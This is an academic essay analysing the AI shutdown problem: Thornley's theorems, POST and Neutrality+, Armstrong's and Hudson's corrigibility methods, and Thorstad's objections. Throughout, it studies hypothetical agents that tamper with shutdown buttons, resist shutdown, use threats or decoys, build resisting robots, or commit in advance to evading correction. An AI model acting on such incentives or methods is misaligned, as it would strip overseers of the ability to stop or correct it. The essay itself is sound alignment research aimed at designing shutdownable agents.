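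In the coin example, the agent's reward would depend on whether somebody would have pressed the button if the agent had only watched the toss, so building the arm would gain it nothing. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method is no use to people who want actual control over an agent, which is the point of a shutdown button. Their second method bases the reward on events that the agent can't influence or tell apart from the real one, such as the random ID checks. This restores control, but only where suitable events exist. They also concede that the corrective reward isn't stable, since an agent that deleted it would gain and lose nothing. They suggest weakening its penalty slightly so that the agent has some reason to keep it.

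*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) takes a related approach and proves that an added safety layer counteracts an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), this approach has trouble with agents that can reason about themselves and their shutdown signals as part of the world.

### Ignoring chances or consequences

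Thornley regards Better Chances as a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. That seems right for an agent's ordinary work, because an agent that didn't care how likely its experiments were to succeed would be useless. But an agent could care about those chances without caring how likely its button is to be pressed. Suppose it prefers staying on for certain to shutting down for certain, but is indifferent among all the probabilities of shutdown in between. It is then indifferent among Prevent, Leave and Cause, and it could still be very good at its ordinary work.

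This agent still isn't reliably safe. If tampering could make it impossible to press the button, Prevent would mean staying on for certain, and the agent would choose it. Indifference also gives the agent no reason to pick Leave when all three actions are equally easy.

We might therefore want the agent to prefer one particular chance of the button being pressed. If it prefers 50%, it leaves the button alone whenever people are 50% likely to press it. But if people are 90% likely to press it and the agent can lower that to 50%, the agent tampers. To choose Leave in every situation, it must prefer whatever the chance would be without its interference. Its preference between a 50% and a 90% chance then changes with the situation, so it must also violate Option Set Independence, unless it simply dislikes tampering.

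Backward Induction seems even harder to give up. Thornley says an agent without it wouldn't think even one timestep ahead. But an agent might plan well in its ordinary work and fail to plan only when it comes to the button. If it makes no prediction about what tampering would do, we can't use the First Theorem to predict which action it will choose. It might leave the button alone, or tamper with it out of habit because disabling interruptions has helped it before.

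Hudson's more definite proposal lets the agent refuse any shutdown request or change of goal without penalty. The reward for each action is what that action would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused all such requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent optimizes only for this immediate reward, but it can still pursue distant goals because the reward includes long-range forecasts.

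In Hudson's example, an agent wants to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A detour leads to a switch that disables the requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests, the detour is worth 9, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|
| Direct route, accept requests | 10.1 |
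| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 |
| Detour, accept requests | 9.1 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 9 |

The agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that, under a mild condition, until the first request arrives a transformed agent does as well at its original goal as an untransformed one. This answers Thornley's worry about usefulness, at least in Hudson's model.

It is less clear whether the agent violates Backward Induction. It does when judged by its original goal, because it chooses as if it would refuse a request that it will in fact accept, but it makes no mistake when judged by its new reward.

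Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from blocking requests when it loses nothing by doing so. Tampering involves no loss in a shutdown-influencing state, so the transformed agent would be indifferent among Prevent, Leave and Cause there, much like Armstrong's agent. The advantage is that even the slightest loss from tampering would make the transformed agent choose Leave.

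### Minding the tampering itself

An agent that dislikes tampering with its button can avoid the First Theorem's conclusion and still be coherent everywhere. If the beetle agent scores each lottery by its expected number of facts, minus 2 if it has tampered, then Prevent scores 3.8, Leave scores 5 and Cause scores 2.2, so it chooses Leave.

Thornley worries that a trained dislike would be too narrow. Suppose, for example, that we reward an agent for not blocking a person's way to the button, until it reliably lets the person through. Thornley lists other methods it could still try, including misleading arguments, threats, a decoy button, and getting another agent to do the blocking. We could train against each of these, but there might still be methods we hadn't thought of. The Third Theorem adds to the worry, because it implies that a patient agent may be willing to give up a lot to find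 such a method.

Hudson gives a simple case of the same difficulty. Penalising an agent for refusing shutdown requests gives it a reason to prevent them, while rewarding it for accepting them gives it a reason to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

Even a fully general dislike may be too weak. An agent that ranks lotteries by expected score chooses Leave over Prevent only if

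penalty for tampering > (reduction in the chance of a press) × (score from staying on − score from shutting down).

When Prevent cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, a penalty of 2 facts is enough to deter the agent from choosing it, as long as staying on is worth less than 5 extra facts. If the agent finds a much better opportunity in deployment than it met in training, the penalty will no longer be enough.

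*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* similarly concludes that the bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction has to exceed the most that the agent could gain on its task by disobeying, and that if the agent has several tasks, the bonus has to grow with their number. This is part of the paper's case for giving the instruction infinite priority, which would fix a dislike that is too weak but not one that is too narrow. The paper argues that "shut down when told" is clearer than most moral rules. That is true of the instruction itself, but it is harder to say what counts as evading it, as Thornley's list of methods shows.

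Soares and colleagues' deeper objection to penalties is that an agent penalised for deception still gains from changing what its programmers believe, so it has an incentive to look for ways of doing so that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if we expect the search to fail. They compare adding a penalty to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. This objection applies to a penalty added to a goal that favours tampering, and has less force against an agent that doesn't want to stay on.

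### When people ask the agent to stop

Thorstad argues that if agents already respond to requests, we needn't train in a special dislike of tampering. He adds a step to the shutdown-influencing state in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The agent takes any such request into account when it then chooses among Prevent, Leave and Cause.

The request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose it makes the beetle agent think there is a 5% chance that staying on will lead to a disaster, which it scores at −100. Staying on is now worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7, and shutting down is still worth 4, so the agent switches from Prevent to Cause.

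The request also becomes part of the histories the agent compares. An agent that cares about doing what people ask might therefore violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation only in histories that contain a request.

These two responses differ in what they imply about the time before anyone has asked the agent to stop. Suppose the agent cares about facts and about not defying requests, and there is a 50% chance that someone will ask it to stop. If asked, it will obey and finish with 4 facts; otherwise it will finish with 6. If it can cut the chance of being asked to 10%, perhaps by disconnecting a phone, its expected number of facts rises from 5 to 5.8. Doing this defies no one, because nobody has asked yet. This is the First Theorem's problem again, applied to the request instead of the button press. An agent that also cared about wishes people hadn't yet voiced might leave the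 phone connected, but that concern is broader and harder to train.

An agent that treats requests as evidence has a good reason to keep the phone connected, and so to protect people's ability to stop it. Suppose carrying on would lead to disaster in 5% of cases, and people ask the agent to stop in exactly those cases. With the phone connected, the agent's expected utility is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.9. Without it, the agent carries on into the disaster, and its expected utility is only 0.7. This part of Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger than it first appears.

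However, it works only while the agent trusts people's judgement. With the numbers above, the agent will still prefer to stay on unless a request convinces it that the chance of disaster is more than about 1.9%. Thorstad cites work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent is unsure what a person wants and learns from the person's behaviour. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, this work itself found that an agent has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what the person wants and knows the person is irrational.

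Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain about the wrong thing. It tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know how. It would be keen to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist if people tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

Training can also fail to produce the conditional preference that Thorstad has in mind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* warns that if the training examples don't record whether the user wanted the agent to shut down, the agent will learn whichever preference was more common. It will then want to be on, or want to be off, regardless of what anyone has told it.

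Thorstad replies to such worries that an agent can fall well short of doing everything we want and still heed an emphatic warning about a catastrophe. He says that anyone who uses the First Theorem to argue for existential risk has to show that future agents will be badly confused about human wishes or largely unconcerned with them. That is a fair demand on the argument from the theorem to catastrophe. But Thornley wants assurance that an agent will leave its button alone in all likely circumstances, including ordinary ones in which nobody has warned it of anything. Knowing that most agents would heed a warning doesn't provide that assurance.

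## Preferences that are incomplete only across shutdown times

Thornley's proposal, POST, changes which outcomes an agent ranks against each other, whereas Armstrong's correction and a trained dislike of tampering change how much it values certain outcomes. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length and none between lives of different lengths. It is the most developed example of an agent whose preferences are orderly in its ordinary work and unusual only about when it shuts down.

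The agent in the earlier example may find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long life. As a POST-agent, it prefers more facts to fewer when the two lives are equally long. But when choosing between a short life with 5 facts and a long life with none, it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. It has a preferential gap in all 36 pairs of short and long lives, and adding facts to either life would not make it prefer one to the other.

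Preferences that are incomplete only across shutdown times violate Completeness, which Thornley's proof of the Second Theorem needs to infer indifference from a lack of preference. Without Completeness, the agent can prefer a long life with 4 facts to a long life with 3 and still have no preference between either of them and any short life. These gaps in its preferences also block the proof of the Third Theorem.

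The First Theorem doesn't assume Completeness, although *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes complete preferences as a condition common to the shutdown theorems. A POST-agent can satisfy all of the First Theorem's conditions on the eleven lotteries in the proof set. The theorem implies tampering only for agents that prefer U to P or P to U, and a POST-agent has neither preference.

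### Why the gaps aren't enough

An agent can still be unsafe even if the theorems don't apply to it. Thornley imagines a POST-agent that cares only about paperclips because its training went wrong. People want to shut it down, and it can allow this or resist.

| Option | If shutdown comes at timestep 2 | If shutdown comes at timestep 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
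| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

If the agent resists, it ends up with 1 fewer paperclip no matter when it is shut down, but it is much more likely to have the longer life. An agent that maximises expected paperclips therefore resists.

POST alone doesn't determine what the POST-agent does, because POST covers preferences between single lives and these options are lotteries. A condition that Thornley calls *Negative Dominance* helps. Under it, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible life in the first to some possible life in the second. Resist gives fewer paperclips than Allow at each length, and the agent has no preferences between lives of different lengths. So it prefers no life in Resist to any life in Allow, and therefore can't prefer Resist.

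But it needn't prefer Allow either. If it has no preference between the two, it will choose at random and sometimes resist. So an agent can have a preferential gap between every short life and every long one, satisfy Negative Dominance, and still be unsafe.

### An aversion to costly shifts

Thornley supplies the missing condition, called *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts* (ILPACS). Suppose an ice cream shop is giving away cones, and the spin of a wheel determines which of five flavours you get. You have no preference between any of the flavours. For a dollar, the server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice. You would turn this down, whether your lack of preference was indifference or a gap.

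More exactly, let X be a mixture of several lotteries between which the agent has no preference, with each proportion above 0 and below 1. Let Y be a mixture of the same number of lotteries, perhaps in different proportions within the same limits, where each lottery is no better than its counterpart in X and at least one is worse. ILPACS then requires the agent to prefer X to Y.

Thornley gives two reasons to expect this of competent agents. First, someone who violated the condition might leave the choice of flavour to the wheel on Monday, when they could have picked one themselves, and then pay to bias the wheel on Tuesday, when they couldn't pick. Second, training would discourage violations. If an agent that fetches coffee bribes the barista to raise the chance of getting the right-hand one of two identical cups, it wastes its user's money, and the user will train it to stop.

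In the paperclip example, Allow is a mixture of a short life with 1 paperclip and a long life with 3, and the agent has no preference between the two. Resist is a mixture of a short life with 0 paperclips and a long life with 2, each worse than the life of the same length in Allow. By ILPACS, the agent prefers Allow, even though it expects fewer paperclips from Allow than from Resist.

The general result, *Neutrality*, applies to two lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths of life. If the agent likes the first at least as much as the second given each length, and prefers it given at least one, it reliably chooses the first, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. Even if the long life contained a million paperclips, the agent would allow shutdown as long as resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip at each length. A trained dislike of tampering, by contrast,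 has to grow with what the agent could gain by staying on.

Reasoning of this kind can go wrong. In an example from the decision theorist James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you will wish you hadn't paid. But you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley replies that the example depends on you preferring to pay and have an intact windshield over not paying and having a smashed one. The POST-agent has no matching preference for a long life with 2 paperclips over a short life with 1.

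Two more assumptions extend the result to situations with many options. *Maximality* means that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest. *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* (ReSIC) means that for each available way of resisting, there is an available way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good given every length and better given at least one. Neutrality then implies that for each way of resisting, the agent prefers some available way of allowing shutdown, so by Maximality it never resists.

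### How much coherence the argument needs

Thornley derives Neutrality from a broader condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries* (POSL). POST and Negative Dominance together rule out preferences between lotteries that share no lengths. POSL also rules out preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths, such as a guaranteed short life and a gamble between a short life and a long one.

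The argument for this second part uses six options. In this version, the agent earns money for its user, and three states of the world are equally likely.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short life | $3, short life | $3, short life |
| B | $2, short life | $2, short life | $5, long life |
| C | $1, short life | $4, long life | $4, long life |
| D | $3, long life | $3, long life | $3, long life |
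| E | $5, short life | $2, long life | $2, long life |
| F | $4, short life | $4, short life | $1, long life |

In two of the three states, the agent prefers each option's outcome to the next option's, and F's outcome to A's. In the remaining state, the two lives differ in length, so the agent has no preference between them. If the agent followed the natural rule of preferring an option that will probably turn out better and can't turn out worse, it would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on to F, and it would also prefer F to A.

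Thornley excludes this with two conditions. *Acyclicity* forbids preferences that form a circle. *Non-Arbitrariness* means that if the agent has any preference between lotteries that share only some lengths, it must also prefer options that are likely enough to turn out better than the alternative and never turn out worse. If turning out better in two states out of three isn't likely enough, we can build a longer circle with more states. Acyclicity forbids these circles, so the agent must have no preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths.

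Neutrality requires weaker assumptions than this. Its proof splits each lottery into parts by length and relies on the agent having no preference between those parts, which have no lengths in common, so POST, Negative Dominance and ILPACS are enough. Thornley doesn't point this out, but it means the paperclip agent would choose Allow over Resist even if its preferences between some other lotteries formed a cycle.

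The agent violates Completeness in its preferences about its shutdown button, but it still has to satisfy Negative Dominance and ILPACS on lotteries that involve its shutdown. Without ILPACS, it could resist shutdown at random.

POSL also makes the proposal depend more on the agent's probabilities. Suppose resisting made shutdown at timestep 2 impossible. Resist would then give a long life with 2 paperclips for certain, and it would share only one length with Allow. Neutrality wouldn't apply, POSL would leave the agent without a preference, and by Maximality it would choose at random, even though resisting loses a paperclip. The safety argument therefore depends on Thornley's claim that competent agents never assign zero probability to a possible shutdown time. An agent that rounded very small probabilities down to zero might resist even when resisting lost it paperclips.

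### When tampering is free

In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent loses nothing by tampering. Given either length, none of its three actions is better than the others, so Neutrality doesn't favour Leave.

If the agent also satisfies the First Theorem's conditions on the eleven lotteries, we can derive what it will do.

1. It has no preference between U-Leave and P-Leave. By Better Chances, it has no preference between Leave and Low-risk Leave, which mix these two lotteries in different proportions. (This uses the direction of Better Chances that the First Theorem's proof doesn't need.)
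2. It is indifferent between Low-risk Leave and Prevent. If it preferred either Prevent or Leave to the other, Transitivity would give it a preference between Low-risk Leave and Leave, which it doesn't have.
3. The same reasoning applies to Cause, so the agent has no preference among its three actions.
4. By Maximality, it chooses among them at random, and sometimes chooses Prevent.

Maximality doesn't determine how likely the agent is to choose each action. If each action has a one-third chance, an agent that passes through ten such states has a 98% chance of choosing Prevent at least once.

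Thornley thinks such situations are rare, because resisting almost always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goal. People can also add to what the agent loses, for example by refusing to trade with agents that resist, or by training the agent to dislike resisting. A weak dislike is enough, because it doesn't have to outweigh anything. It also doesn't have to cover every method of resisting, as long as the agent loses something else by using the methods it leaves out.

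ReSIC can fail in other ways. For example, a paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It loses no paperclips by doing so, and it has no better alternative. Thornley regards this as an accident that engineers can guard against by installing several independent buttons.

The case is harder when surviving is evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose an agent that resists and survives to timestep 3 would conclude that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips by then. Allowing shutdown is still better if shutdown comes early (1 paperclip to 0), but resisting is now better if it comes late (10 to 3). Neutrality therefore doesn't apply, and the agent may resist.

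Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, an agent that survives after a feeble attempt expects 11 paperclips, so it prefers that attempt, which raises its chance of the longer life only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects an agent to be more uncertain about whether people will let it carry on than about its own power. In that case, surviving after leaving people free to shut it down would be more favourable evidence. The first reply seems weaker, since it assumes that an attempt that uses few resources will also be ineffective. An agent that found an effective method using few resources would have no reason to avoid it.

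The agent might also build other machines that resist shutdown, a problem that Armstrong's correction shares. In a forum comment, Thornley concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee against this. The agent would build them if doing so looked good enough given each possible length of life. However, exact copies would share its neutrality, and making a capable agent without it would probably require a new training process, which people could watch for. The agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing.

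### Complete preferences in deployment

Neutrality doesn't settle many ordinary choices either. In Exploit or Invest, the agent can exploit and earn $1 now, or invest and earn nothing now and $3 later. Exploiting is better if shutdown comes early and investing is better if it comes late, so neither option is at least as good as the other in both cases. A useful agent needs some way to weigh the two cases against each other.

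Thornley's answer is *Neutrality+*. For each length of life, the agent works out an option's expected utility given that length. It then adds these utilities without weighting them by the probability of each length, and chooses the option with the highest total. Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The sum needs a common scale for lives of different lengths. Engineers can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles, such as an even chance of an extra dollar in a short life and an even chance of an extra dollar in a long life. Thornley calls this the *Ramsey Yardstick*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. With that scale, the proof goes as follows for Exploit or Invest:

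1. Take an even gamble between a short life with $0 and a long life with $2.50. Invest gives $0 and $3, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to this gamble.
2. Move $1.20 from the long life to the short one, which makes an even gamble between $1.20 and $1.30. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between the two gambles.
3. Exploit gives $1 at either length, so by Neutrality the agent prefers the second gamble to Exploit.
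4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

When there are more lengths, the second step may need to be repeated, and Thornley then uses a version of Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. Two of the First Theorem's structural premises help make the agent useful here.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, even if it knows exactly how tampering would change the probabilities. Engineers can also scale the payoffs in short and long lives so that the agent acts as if early shutdown were unlikely. If a dollar in a short life counts for as much as 50 cents in a long one, the agent acts as if the short life were half as probable as the long one. Armstrong's agents act as if they will never be shut down, so they make long-term investments even when shutdown is almost certain to come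 first. Thornley revised the paper in July 2026, and its abstract still bases the case for both safety and usefulness on Neutrality+.

Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over all lotteries that share the same lengths, because it can always compare two totals. If competent agents only choose between such lotteries, the agent's preferences are complete over every option it meets in deployment. The gaps are between options it meets only in training, such as a guaranteed short life and a guaranteed long one. Thornley describes the role of these gaps as vital but indirect.

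The Second Theorem applies to the options the agent faces in deployment, but its implication there is harmless. Suppose tampering is free and the agent is indifferent between Leave and Prevent. The theorem implies that any improvement to Leave will make the agent prefer Leave to Prevent, so even the slightest loss from tampering is enough to make the agent leave the button alone.

We could show that the agent will tamper when tampering is free only if it had a preference between U and P. Both are in the First Theorem's proof set, but the agent has a preferential gap between them and can't choose either in deployment. So the theorems don't apply to an agent just because its preferences are complete over the options available to it. Its preferences would have to be complete over the pairs that the proofs compare.

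An engineer who examined only the agent's choices in deployment would find no gaps in its preferences and might conclude that it was an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with odd beliefs about shutdown. To find the gaps, the engineer would have to offer the agent a choice between shutdown at one definite time and shutdown at another.

### Recklessness

Neutral agents might take foolish risks, like a person who was certain that nothing they did could affect when they died. In Work or Steal, stealing earns more immediately than working but will probably lead people to shut the agent down. If the agent is still running at the next timestep, it earns another $100.

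| Option | If shut down early | If shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 1% | 100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 99% | 3 |

Stealing brings in a dollar more at each length, so the agent steals and gives up an expected $97 of its user's money. It also allows shutdown in the paperclip example because it ignores the probabilities.

Thornley replies that any imperfectly aligned agent will sometimes make choices people dislike, but that this one lets people shut it down afterwards. They can then retrain it to care about obeying the law. If retraining lowers the value of stealing from 2 to 0 at the first timestep, working becomes better at each trajectory length, so the agent works. Engineers would have to get POST right the first time, but they could correct the agent's other preferences by trial and error.

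This is a good reply for mistakes that people notice and can undo. It is weaker for a single reckless act that does lasting damage, because shutdown would come too late. The threat of shutdown also can't deter a neutral agent from such an act, though it might deter an agent that wanted to stay on.

### Commitments made before the news arrives

Soares and colleagues found that an agent with Armstrong's correction may arrange for someone to press its button only when things go badly, which they call managing the news. Neutral agents do this too. In Thornley's version, an agent that will earn $1 at each of the first two timesteps is waiting for a coin toss. If the news is bad, it will earn nothing more and shut down at timestep 4. If the news is good, it could earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down first, at timestep 3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown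 only if the news is good.

| Option | Expected dollars given shutdown at timestep 3 | Expected dollars given shutdown at timestep 4 | Total under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | 2 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Build it for nothing | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Build it for $1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The robot raises the agent's average earnings in long lives because more of them now follow good news, though it doesn't change what the agent earns after any particular result. Neutrality requires the agent to build the robot if it is free, while Neutrality+ requires the agent not to build it if it costs $1. With these numbers, the agent would build it at any price below about 42 cents.

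Thornley points out that the agent has to commit in advance to resisting shutdown. Once the good news has arrived, spending resources on resistance only makes the agent worse off at each length, so it allows shutdown. People can therefore discourage such commitments by making them require more resources. The agent's reversal after the good news violates Independence, which raises the question of whether it would change its own preferences.

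A neutral agent will also use the cheapest method of committing itself, even if people are almost sure to notice. In one example, the agent builds the robot openly because this saves it 50 cents at every later shutdown time, even though the chance of immediate shutdown is 99% instead of 1%. If the cheapest method were secret, Thornley expects the agent would commit mainly to shutting itself down after any news except the very best. That would be fairly harmless, but it would make the agent much less useful.

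### The loss in performance

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their work, and compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay taxes because they will have more money if they don't, whether or not they go to jail. As in Joyce's windshield example, this reasoning ignores how the choice affects the outcome, since not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can given each length of life, but ignores its ability to make its life longer.

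In Thorstad's example, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins. The game lasts two timesteps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins. An agent trained to satisfy POST presses it only some of the time. We can make the difference between the two agents as large as we like by adding coins that can be reached only in the longer game. But if the POST-trained agent chooses each length half the time, on average it loses at most half the coins an ordinary agent would collect. With ten possible lengths, each chosen equally often, it could lose 90% if coins were available at only one of them.

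Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collects in a game of the length it chose. They grant that the expected number of coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But to do well on that measure, an agent would have to prefer the longer game, which would violate POST.

Thornley's reply to the windshield example defends the agent against a charge of bad reasoning, since the agent has no preference that it fails to satisfy. The reply doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because the user does want more coins.

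Thorstad's example is also a choice between games of known length, which Thornley expects agents to meet only in training. In deployment, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ chooses at random only when two options are tied. It can still lose a great deal, such as the $97 in Work or Steal. A neutral agent wouldn't spend a minute asking to finish a job before someone switched it off, even if a week's work would otherwise be lost.

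But people can decide for themselves to keep the agent running, so the loss should be largest where they don't know what they would gain by waiting. The agent still protects itself against accidents that aren't shutdowns. In Cross or Wait, the trash-collecting robot waits for the road to clear because waiting has an expected utility of 3, compared with 2 for crossing.

Thorstad calls the loss a *safety tax* and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown otherwise. Nobody yet knows how large the tax is in realistic work, and a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves measuring it to future research.

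## Whether incoherence can stay in one region

The beetle agent has circular preferences about research topics but coherent preferences about its button. A POST-agent has preferential gaps between short and long lives but complete preferences over its options in deployment. Transitivity and Completeness allow such divisions because neither condition connects preferences about one subject to preferences about another. Independence does connect them, because it ties a preference between two lotteries to preferences between mixtures that contain them, and we can mix any lottery with any other.

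### How Independence copies incoherence

Suppose the beetle agent satisfies Independence for all lotteries. Now mix a 1% chance of each research topic into Leave:

- 0.01 volcanoes + 0.99 Leave
- 0.01 glaciers + 0.99 Leave
- 0.01 rivers + 0.99 Leave

Independence implies that the agent prefers the volcano mixture to the glacier mixture, the glacier mixture to the river mixture, and the river mixture to the volcano mixture, just as it ranks the topics. Its preferences therefore cycle among lotteries whose probabilities are all within one percentage point of Leave's. We could use a smaller weight than 1%, or replace Leave with any other lottery, so a cycle anywhere produces cycles arbitrarily close to every lottery.

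Gaps spread in the same way. Suppose the agent prefers Y⁺ to Y but has no preference between X and either of them. Independence is an "if and only if" condition, so it preserves a lack of preference as well as a preference. If we mix X, Y and Y⁺ with the same lottery Z in the same proportion, the agent's preferences among the three mixtures follow the same pattern.

A region of lotteries is *open* if, for each lottery in it, the region also contains every lottery with nearly the same probabilities. An agent that satisfies Independence everywhere can't have complete preferences throughout an open region and gaps elsewhere. If it had a gap between any two lotteries, mixing the same small chance of each into a lottery in the region would produce a gap there too. For the same reason, it can't have cyclic preferences only outside the region.

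The eleven lotteries in the First Theorem's proof don't form an open region. The copied cycle comes close to Leave, but none of its members is on the list, because each includes some chance of a research topic. An agent can therefore satisfy Independence everywhere and still keep its cycle out of the proof set. For example, suppose it compares two lotteries only in these cases:

1. If they differ only in the chances of the six lives at the button, it ranks them by expected number of facts.
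2. If they differ only because some probability has moved from one research topic to another, it prefers the lottery with more of the topic it likes better.

Mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which chances differ or in which direction, so the agent satisfies Independence. It is coherent about all the lotteries we can make from the six lives, and the restricted First Theorem implies it will choose Prevent. But it can't be coherent about every lottery close to Leave.

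Independence also constrains the agent more tightly as it covers more lotteries. If we treat P and U as single lotteries, an agent can prefer Leave to both Prevent and Cause without violating Independence among those five lotteries. Adding a lottery with a 70% chance of a press rules this out. Suppose the agent prefers Leave to Prevent. Mixing Leave evenly with Cause gives the 70% lottery, and mixing Prevent evenly with Cause gives a 50% chance, which is the same as Leave. The agent must therefore prefer the 70% lottery to Leave. Since the 70% lottery is an even mixture of Leave and Cause, the agent must also prefer Cause to Leave. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017) use the same step in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* to show that, under Independence, a preference depends only on the direction in which two lotteries differ.

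### Why a neutral agent violates Independence

Neutrality+ makes an agent ignore the probabilities of different lengths of life. If there are finitely many possible lengths, the lotteries that give every length some chance form an open region, because a small enough change in the probabilities leaves them all positive. Under Neutrality+, the agent's preferences are complete throughout this region. But a POST-agent has a gap between a short life for certain and a long life for certain, and Independence would require a gap inside the region too. A POST-agent that satisfies Neutrality+ must therefore violate Independence.

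For example, the agent has no preference between a short life with $5 and a long life with $0. We can mix each option, half and half, with an even gamble between a short life with $0 and a long life with $0. The mixture containing the $5 then averages $3.33 in short lives, while the other averages $0. Both average $0 in long lives, so the agent prefers the mixture containing the $5.

Thornley gives an example in which mixing reverses a preference. The lottery Z is a long life with $1 for certain.

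| Lottery | Chance of a short life | Average in short lives | Average in long lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | $1 | $6 |
| Y | 20% | $1 | $5 |
| Half X, half Z | 40% | $1 | $1.83 |
| Half Y, half Z | 10% | $1 | $2.78 |

The agent prefers X to Y because it earns as much with X in short lives and more in long ones. But when each is mixed with Z, the agent prefers the mixture that contains Y. Z lowers the average in long lives, and it does so more in the mixture with X, where Z accounts for five-sixths of the chance of a long life, than in the mixture with Y, where Z accounts for five-ninths.

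The agent violates Independence even when its options, unlike X and Y, carry the same chances of shutdown. Exploit and Invest are two such options, and the agent prefers Invest by a total of 3 to 2. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that this choice will arise, and otherwise the agent will have a long life in which it earns nothing. If it has to decide in advance, Exploit scores $1 in short lives and about $0.10 in long ones, while Invest scores nothing in short lives and about $0.30 in long ones. Exploit now has the higher total, about $1.10 to $0.30. Because the agent is neutral about shutdown, it plans to exploit, although it would invest if it waited until the choice arose.

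One condition in Thornley's 2025 proof of Neutrality+ needs narrowing for the same reason. If every length has the same chance under X as under Y and the agent is indifferent between them, the condition requires the agent to remain indifferent after we mix both with *any* third lottery. If X is an even gamble between a short life with $1 and a long life with $0, and Y is an even gamble between a short life with $0 and a long life with $1, the Ramsey Yardstick makes the agent indifferent between them. Mixing each, half and half, with a long life with $0 changes the totals to $1 and about $0.33, so under Neutrality+ the agent is no longer indifferent. Restricting the condition to third lotteries that share no lengths with X and Y removes the conflict, and the proof applies the condition only in those cases.

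### Gaps and sudden jumps

Results from economics limit incompleteness in another way. They use two conditions that rule out sudden jumps in preference:

- *The Archimedean condition*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does so after we mix a small enough chance of any third lottery into X.
- *Mixture continuity*: if the agent weakly prefers a mixture of X and Y to Z however small the share of X, it also weakly prefers Y to Z.

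*A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations* (Schmeidler, 1971) proved that a transitive agent with at least one strict preference can compare every pair of options if its preferences are continuous in both directions and its options form a connected space. *Continuity and Completeness under Risk* (Dubra, 2010) used this result to show that an agent with at least one strict preference must satisfy Completeness if its preferences over lotteries are transitive and it satisfies Independence and both conditions above.

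The reasoning behind Schmeidler's result relies on sets that have no edge.

1. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and collect all the options that it either prefers to Y or likes less than X. Continuity ensures that no small change takes an option out of this set, and that no series of ever smaller changes inside it leads out of it. We can move gradually from any lottery to any other, so the set contains every lottery.
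2. Now suppose the agent has a gap between V and W. By the same reasoning, the two are either both better than Y or both worse than X. Say they are both better than Y.
3. The options worse than both V and W also form a set without an edge, and Y is in it. This set must then contain every lottery, including V. But V can't be worse than itself.

Dubra's theorem doesn't apply to neutral agents, because they violate Independence. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) reaches the same conclusion without Independence and with a weaker form of Transitivity. A POST-agent that satisfies the weaker form of Transitivity must therefore violate at least one of the two continuity conditions.

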